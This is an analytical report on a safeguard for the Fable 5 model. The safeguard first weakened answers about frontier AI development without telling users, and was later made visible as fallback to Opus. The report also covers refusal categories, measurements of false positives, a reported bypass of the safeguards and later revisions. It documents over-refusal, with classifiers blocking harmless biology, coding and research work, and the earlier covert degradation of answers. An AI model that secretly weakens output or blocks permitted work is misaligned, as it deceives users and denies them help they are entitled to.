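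None of this would reveal the original practice if Anthropic resumed it. An internally weakened version of Fable 5 might not resemble Opus 4.8, and outsiders still have no full-strength answers to compare it with. Users can tell from a notice that the safeguard acted, but when they see no notice, they have to take Anthropic's word that it left the answer alone.

Cai and colleagues suggest reducing this dependence with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove to an outsider which program and weights they are running. Anthropic would have to adopt them, and someone independent would have to inspect the approved program, since it could contain a rule for weakening certain answers. Until such checks exist, outsiders could rely on employees. Forethought argues that an employee could reasonably blow the whistle if a company broke a pledge not to use undisclosed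 interventions.

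## What the apology said and how the visible version works

Anthropic said in statements to Wired and Fortune that it had made the wrong tradeoff and was sorry for not getting the balance right. In the Fortune statement, it also warned about false positives. It also apologized in a longer ClaudeDevs post, where it gave a reason and a timetable.

### What Anthropic regretted and what it promised

Anthropic presented the hidden version as a poor design decision. In the post, which Willison reproduced, it told users they should have "visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". That comes close to admitting that it owed them notice from the start, but Anthropic did not say it had misled anyone. It also offered nothing, such as a refund or a list of affected requests, to customers who had already received weakened answers. Anthropic was storing all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so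 it might have been able to trace those requests if it had logged when the safeguard acted.

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because doing so let it ship quickly "with very few false positives". Haste explains why Anthropic had no robust visible classifier ready on 9 June, but not why the launch post left the safeguard out, since adding a sentence would have taken no engineering work.

Anthropic promised that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. The API would return a reason for each refusal. The change would come "in the next few days" to server-side fallback, an option in which Anthropic's servers retry a refused request on another model.

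Anthropic gave no date for reducing false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was working on this as fast as possible, and that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers "to respond to new threats". The post suggests a different cause, which is that a visible filter needs to be robust.

Anthropic seems to have made the main change almost immediately. It wrote in the system card's list of corrections, dated 11 June, that it had already updated the safeguard's behavior. But it suspended Fable 5 the next day because of the government order, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported the model's return on 1 July. So most users had about a day to encounter the visible version before July.

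### A flagged request in the apps

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to speed up the part of a pretraining pipeline that removes duplicate documents, and attaches the existing code. The classifier flags the request.

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, an Opus model then answers in the same conversation, and the app shows a notice of the switch and a label naming the model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. If the engineer next asks about the wording of an email, Opus answers that too.

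The engineer can switch back to Fable 5 at any time, but this may trigger another handover because the original request is still part of the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching back. The engineer can also turn off automatic switching in the apps and in Claude Code. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the engineer decides whether to reword the request or send it to another model.

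The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and the app's memory of earlier conversations. An engineer who asks Fable 5 to correct the spelling in a project's instructions could therefore be switched to another model because Fable 5 also opened a training script. Anthropic says a notice explains the switch, but doesn't say that the notice identifies the text that triggered it, so the engineer might have to guess which text it was.

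### The same request through the API

Developers who build Claude into their own software mostly use the Messages API, where the default is a refusal. If the engineer's company sends the pipeline request this way, the response contains no answer. One field gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, and another gives the category, "frontier_llm", and a short explanation. A mid-June copy of Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, already includes this category.

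The refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error, so a company that monitors its software only for errors would miss it, and its customers might just see an empty reply.

The developer can write code to resend the request to Opus 4.8, have Anthropic's software library resend it, or turn on server-side fallback. With server-side fallback, the developer gets one response, which names the model that wrote the answer and lists every attempt. A marker shows where one model took over from another.

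The marker is useful because the classifier can also interrupt Fable 5 partway through an answer. If the software displays text as the model writes it, Opus 4.8 continues from what Fable 5 has already written. The engineer could end up with a pipeline design that Fable 5 started and Opus 4.8 finished.

For about an hour after a handover, the API keeps a record of which model answered and can send later requests in that conversation straight to it. Replies to those requests have no marker, because no model refused a request on that turn. They still include the model's name, so Anthropic hasn't hidden the switch, but a developer whose software checks only for the marker will miss it.

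When someone uses Claude through another company's product, Anthropic gives the reason to the developer, and the user sees it only if the developer's software displays it. The promise to notify users every time is therefore strongest in Anthropic's own apps.

The API record solves a problem that the hidden version created for people who test models. The UK's AI Security Institute has added support for server-side fallback to Inspect, its testing software. According to the institute's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each answer. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 builds training infrastructure can now separate Fable 5's answers from Opus's.

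In the revised card, Anthropic also says that fallback is automatic on "some Claude interfaces", which it does not name, and that developers can't change it there. The system records each handover as an event in the session. The engineer's job would continue with Opus, and the company could find the handover in the record afterward.

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for AI agents, works differently. A refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. An engineer who left the pipeline job running overnight could find in the morning that it had stopped at the first flagged step.

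### What the stated reason tells a developer

The June guide listed four refusal categories. By late November, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed five, and Anthropic had begun charging for some refusals that occur before the model writes anything.

| Category | What the request could involve | Charge for a refusal before any output, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, attack tools or other cyber harm | No |
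| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods or other biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms (added after June) | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

A refusal can also come without a category. Anthropic explains in a separate billing guide that Fable 5 sometimes declines a request itself, without a classifier blocking it. The reason for stopping is "refusal" in both cases, and the category shows which classifier blocked the request, if one did.

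In the developer guide, Anthropic describes the frontier category as help with competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict, whereas in the card it gave a safety reason. The heading of the card's welfare section also emphasizes competition, with the phrase "our competitive use safeguards". The two reasons are compatible, but a developer who had read only the guide would take the safeguard for an ordinary commercial restriction.

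The category also doesn't show what in the request set off the classifier. It could have been the duplicate-removal step, the number of machines mentioned or something in the attached code. Anthropic warns in the guide that harmless machine learning work can trigger this category, so the engineer may have done nothing wrong and still not know what to change. A more detailed reason would help honest users but would also make the classifier easier to probe.

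In June, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that came before any output. In response to such probing, it now charges for these refusals in three categories, including frontier development, to make it harder to attack the safeguards at scale. It chose the categories where it measures few false positives.

At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request containing 50,000 tokens of code would cost $0.50, plus the cost of the Opus answer. A thousand 400-token probes would cost $4. The charge would therefore do little to deter someone testing short phrases, and it falls more heavily on an honest engineer with a large codebase.

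The choice of fallback model has changed too. In the revised card, Anthropic wrote that flagged requests in the apps go to the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by November, but according to its *Fallback credit*, developers could send refused Fable 5 requests only to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. For the apps, the help page lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and doesn't specify one for frontier development.

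### What changed in the system card

Many of the corrections Anthropic made to the card on 11 June were minor, such as fixes to spelling and chart labels. The largest change was to Section 1.5, where Anthropic replaced the description of the hidden version with a description of the classifiers and the fallback.

Along with the three methods for weakening answers, Anthropic removed its forecast of how much traffic and how many organizations the safeguard would affect, and it did not provide a new one for the visible version. It warned users to expect more false positives, but it had deleted the only published figure they could have used to measure an increase.

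Anthropic made two smaller edits in Section 2.4.3.1, which deals with the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. It deleted the word "further" to make clear that the frontier-development safeguard was no longer a different kind of safeguard from the others. It also deleted the footnote on the alignment of models with the hidden version.

The list of corrections gives the footnote's subject but not its wording. The excerpts that Willison and Interconnects published from the first version come from Section 1.5. The footnote may no longer apply to the product, but researchers would still be interested in anything Anthropic had learned about how deliberately weakening a model affects its alignment.

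Anthropic kept its account of the hidden version in the welfare section and labeled it as the initial one. The card's cover is still dated 9 June, although Section 1.5 now describes a safeguard that Anthropic introduced later. Readers can learn this from the corrections list on page 2, but they have to look elsewhere for the original wording.

The restriction itself and its three examples did not change, and the rationale stayed largely the same. Anthropic still did not define frontier development, so it could decide for itself what counted.

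Anthropic has since changed its examples. Its help page, which it updated at least until September, now lists restricted tasks including distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". Kernels are small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. This new example fits the concern about foreign chips that a spokesperson had raised in June. The list no longer includes pretraining pipelines, but it only gives examples, so the engineer can't be sure that the duplicate-removal request would now get through. With the visible version, people know when the classifier has stopped them, but they still can't tell in advance exactly which requests it will stop.

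### How people received the apology

Some coverage missed what the apology was for. Gizmodo wrote in its subheading that Fable 5 had turned out to be "actually too nerfed", a gaming term for weakened, and that the company was sorry. But the article correctly reported that Anthropic would make the invisible guardrail visible.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic an A+ for reversing the policy within 48 hours without first defending it in public. He gave the explanation a B-. He believed Anthropic had stated its real reasoning, but he wanted it to take more responsibility for the error and say more about how it had happened. A fuller account could have covered, for example, the omission from the launch post.

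Understanding AI reported that Dean Ball, one of the harshest critics, had called the original policy "shockingly hostile". According to Mowshowitz, Ball still thought afterward that Anthropic should have known better, but credited it with doing the right thing once it realized how much people cared.

A notice could only partly address the objections of those who criticized the restriction itself, such as Willison. The quick change had not fully restored Lambert's trust. He had written in his Interconnects essay that he could not rely on the best available model in his own field, building models. With the visible version, he would know when Fable 5 had declined to help him, but he would still have to use Opus instead. He had also argued that researchers need AI they can modify and control, which a notice does not give them.

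Mowshowitz was impatient with people who considered the damage permanent. He expected some of them to hold the episode against Anthropic forever, and pointed out that if a company can't recover from a mistake it corrects in two days, it has to get everything right the first time. AI safety researchers have long worried about having to align powerful systems on the first try.

His argument is fair about the speed of the correction. But Anthropic changed course only after a public protest, so the reversal is better evidence that it responds to criticism than that it would have found the problem itself. The protest depended on Anthropic's disclosure, and if companies conclude that disclosure only causes trouble, they may leave the next hidden safeguard out of the system card.

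## How often the safeguards blocked harmless work, and what changed later

When Anthropic made the frontier-development safeguard visible, it told users to expect more false positives. No published measurement shows how many there were. The available figures mostly concern Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity safeguards, which were visible from the start. These figures show how much harmless work a quickly built visible filter can block, and how fast Anthropic could narrow such a filter is clear from its later revisions.

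### What Anthropic's own figures count

Anthropic wrote in the launch post that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The post described the visible safeguards, so the figure presumably covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation together. It is not a false-positive rate, because it counts correct triggers, such as on someone seeking attack code, as well as mistaken ones, such as on a student with a homework question.

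Some people mistook Anthropic's figure for a false-positive rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but that legitimate security prompts had triggered the guardrails significantly more often in his team's tests. Ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, frequently sent a request to Opus 4.8. Both findings can be true, because security teams often ask about software flaws, while most sessions in Anthropic's average had nothing to do with them.

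The system card reports that the model rarely refused harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and Anthropic's general usage policy. This result covers only refusals by the model itself, and the new classifiers could still block a request that the model would have answered.

Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. In that test, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8. None of these trials came from an attacker, though some of the tasks may have involved security.

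The gap between the scores is larger than expected from the number of handovers. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test, 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the flagged trials had been typical, using Opus for about a fifth of all trials would have lowered Fable 5's score by only 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3), but Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If the entire gap came from the flagged trials, Fable 5 did about 18 points worse than Mythos 5 on those (3.7 / 0.209). The classifiers may have flagged harder tasks, where Opus falls further behind, or Opus may have performed poorly when continuing work that Fable 5 had begun. Part of the difference could also be chance.

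### An exam of 120 harmless questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test, measured false positives more directly. The tester took the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script recorded whether an answer or a policy error came back, so nobody had to judge what counted as a refusal. The tester sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 in the same way.

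Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%.

| Subject | Why the tester included it | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | Clearly harmless | 0 |
| Philosophy | Clearly harmless | 0 |
| Econometrics | Clearly harmless | 0 |
| High-school biology | Harmless, but close to a restricted area | 15 |
| College chemistry | Harmless, but close to a restricted area | 9 |
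| College medicine | Harmless, but close to a restricted area | 8 |
| Virology | In an area the classifiers target | 11 |
| Computer security | In an area the classifiers target | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another was about how many phases can exist in equilibrium in a three-component mixture, a standard topic in chemistry courses.

The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. The rate was 0% for the three clearly harmless subjects and 71% for the three science subjects close to a restricted area. The 43 blocks include 11 in virology, where the tester expected some blocks.

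Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and the first 15 may not be typical of the rest. The tester emphasized that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but even if it treated the two subjects alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten. The evidence that it blocked a lot of elementary biology is much stronger.

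In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". The blocking of all 15 biology questions, which the tester called a misfire, is what one would expect from that policy. Anthropic also called such blocks false positives, but it had chosen to accept them.

The test also exaggerates the inconvenience for people who used Anthropic's apps. The apps sent flagged questions to Opus 4.8, which could answer all of those flagged in the test. In the tester's setup, Claude Code returned an error. The tester warned that one such error could stop a larger job in which several AI agents work together.

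The results date from a single point in time, and Anthropic can adjust a classifier without changing the model. The test also did not measure the frontier-development safeguard, because it had no questions on machine learning. Adding some might not have helped, since none of the 15 computer security questions triggered the cybersecurity classifier. That classifier may respond to practical work such as code and not to textbook knowledge. A classifier aimed at training infrastructure may behave the same way, so a useful test of it would need realistic engineering tasks.

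The closest evidence on harmless AI research comes from the researcher David Manheim, who reported blocks on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment researchers often train and modify models, so a classifier for frontier development could plausibly flag their work. One researcher's experience can show that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs.

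### Why the rates cannot be compared

The published figures range from 0.03% to 36%, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Safeguards involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's launch figure | Sessions | All the visible ones, presumably | Under 5% |
| Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.1 run | Trials, each a long coding task | Probably mostly cybersecurity | 20.9% |
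| Artificial Analysis's index | Benchmark tasks | Probably mostly biology and chemistry | About 8% |
| Independent exam test | Single questions | Biology and chemistry | 36% |
| Anthropic's forecast for the hidden version | Traffic | Frontier development | 0.03% |

A longer piece of work gives a classifier more chances to flag something. If it flags each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n steps is

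1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a single question or step has a 0.47% chance of triggering the classifier, a ten-step session has a 4.6% chance and a 50-step coding task has a 21% chance. The same classifier could therefore produce both "under 5%" and "20.9%". Real steps aren't independent, since a project that triggers a classifier once is likely to trigger it again, but longer tasks are still more likely to trigger it than shorter ones.

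The kind of work matters just as much. The launch figure of under 5% averages over everything people did with Fable 5, most of which was far from any restricted area. The exam's 36% comes from eight subjects, five of which were in or near one. A biologist could therefore be blocked much more often than an accountant.

The 0.03% in the last row was a forecast that counted correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so it can't be used as a false-positive rate for the hidden version, let alone the visible one.

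### The June suspension and the July classifier

The visible version had been in place for about a day when the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

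The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, because in its own tests several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws. It therefore believed the method had not unlocked anything unique to Fable 5, but still trained a new classifier against the method.

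The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The dispute kept the visible version out of use for most of its first three weeks, although it was unrelated to frontier model development.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often or how many ordinary programmers it interrupts.

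By Anthropic's own account, the extra false positives may not have improved security much, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Anthropic's main defense is that it deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier then usually reaches only material inside the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believes the reported technique reached only the margin. By this reasoning, many of the false positives were planned and were not classifier errors.

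Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale could help Anthropic justify a milder response to a minor bypass, and so avoid some false positives.

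After Fable 5 returned, many users were convinced that it had become less intelligent. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking firm found the cause in a day, which was that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The model's weights had not changed. The rerouting would fit the unexpectedly large loss on Terminal-Bench in June.

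The July complaints suggest that a visible safeguard doesn't prevent suspicion, but outsiders could settle this one quickly because there were handovers to find.

### The August biology revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. In its tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and healthcare professionals could get more help from Fable 5 with clinical tasks.

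Anthropic achieved this by rewriting the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends.

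Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic therefore said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To show how hard the boundary is to draw, Anthropic cited the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash.

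The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, not only the mistaken ones, and Anthropic didn't give the rate before or after the change. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 32 blocked exam questions in biology, chemistry and medicine, about five would still have been blocked. The real number could be lower because Anthropic aimed the update at educational and health questions. However, the exam test's published results come from a single run.

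The biology filter's revision matters for the frontier-development safeguard mainly because it was quick. Anthropic went from blocking almost all biology to a much narrower filter in just under two months, even with the suspension in between. Frontier development may be harder to define than biology, but the revision shows that a visible filter launched in a hurry can be narrowed later.

### The safeguards of Fable 5.1

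Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, along with Mythos 5.1, which again had the same weights but looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new model partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

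Axios reported that users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and that some would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure probably refers to the August improvement rather than a second cut of the same size. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Anthropic did change the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1. It widened the safety margin because the model was more capable of cyberattacks, but it also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both could be true if the classifier had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic also began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which security teams do routinely. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of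 Opus 5.

The baseline for the 60% reduction is unclear. If Anthropic was comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 after the July update, part of the reduction only undid the increase in flags that the update had caused.

The safeguards continued to hinder harmless programming work. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards. In paddo's view, the tasks involved no cybersecurity. The gap in June was 3.7 points, but Anthropic had since moved to a newer edition of the test, so the increase doesn't show that the safeguards had become more intrusive. paddo also points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack happened on the fallback model. A handover to that model can therefore leave a user with less protection as well as less ability.

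### Where the frontier-development safeguard stands

A reader of the Fable 5.1 system card could easily think that Anthropic had dropped the frontier-development safeguard. Its introduction has no section like the one in the earlier card where Anthropic disclosed the hidden version. The introduction gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted domains, and no heading in the table of contents mentions limits on frontier development.

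The safeguard was still in place in mid-October. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which by then covered both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, listed "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that lead to a fallback. The disclosure had moved from the system card to a help page, which is arguably a better place for ordinary users because they are more likely to look up a notice they have just seen than to read a technical report of a few hundred pages.

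It is less clear whether Anthropic has narrowed the safeguard. The word "narrow" isn't evidence of a change, because Anthropic had already described these classifiers as narrowly targeted in June. The changed examples on the help page are inconclusive too. Anthropic gave at least some indication of the effect of the biology and cybersecurity revisions when it announced them, but it has not published a comparable account of any revision to the frontier-development classifier.

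The evidence is less direct for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but not for frontier development. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Mythos differs from Fable in having more permissive safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity", so the safeguards may also differ in other areas.

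In late November, Anthropic's developer guide still listed frontier development as a reason for refusal. The guide addresses users of "Claude Fable models" in general, but its opening list names only Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 from that family. The safeguard therefore remained in use after the release of Fable 5.2, but these sources don't confirm that it applies to that model.

Anthropic is unlikely to have removed the restriction from its strongest public model, because the original reason for it had become more pressing. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, published a few days before his review, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. In June, Anthropic had put the speedup well below a factor of 2. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 remained below its threshold for automated research. If a rival could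 get even part of that speedup from Fable 5.2, Anthropic would have a stronger argument for restricting the model's help than it had for Fable 5.

Anthropic has expanded vetted access only for biology and cybersecurity. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use Claude models with looser biology safeguards, and the Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic said it had recently expanded both programs, and it invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. It has not announced a program for AI developers or AI safety researchers.

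Some organizations may have incidentally avoided the frontier-development classifier because they had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the June models that Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers that can decline requests on Fable 5. If that is literally true, a Project Glasswing partner could ask Mythos 5 to improve a pretraining pipeline and get its full help. But Anthropic selected those partners because they defend important software, so an academic group that studies how models learn could not apply on the basis of that research.

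Anthropic does not give a false-positive rate for the frontier-development safeguard in any of these documents. It comes closest when discussing billing, but gives no numbers there either. On the help page, it says that its false-positive rates were lowest, as of September 2026, in the three categories where it charges for refusals. In the developer guide, it refers instead to "low volumes of false positives".

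The two phrases describe different quantities. A classifier can make few mistakes in total just because few people ask about its subject. A machine learning engineer would mainly want to know how often the classifier flags ordinary machine learning work, and neither phrase gives that rate.

The false-positive rates also depend on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic defined false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a block on a drug developer's toxicology question is correct, because Anthropic intends to restrict toxicology. This may explain why biology had one of the lowest false-positive rates even though Fable 5.1 was still unsuitable for professional biologists. Similarly, Anthropic could count a refusal to help a university group build distributed training infrastructure as correct because such infrastructure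 is on its list, even if the group poses none of the risks the safeguard is meant to reduce.
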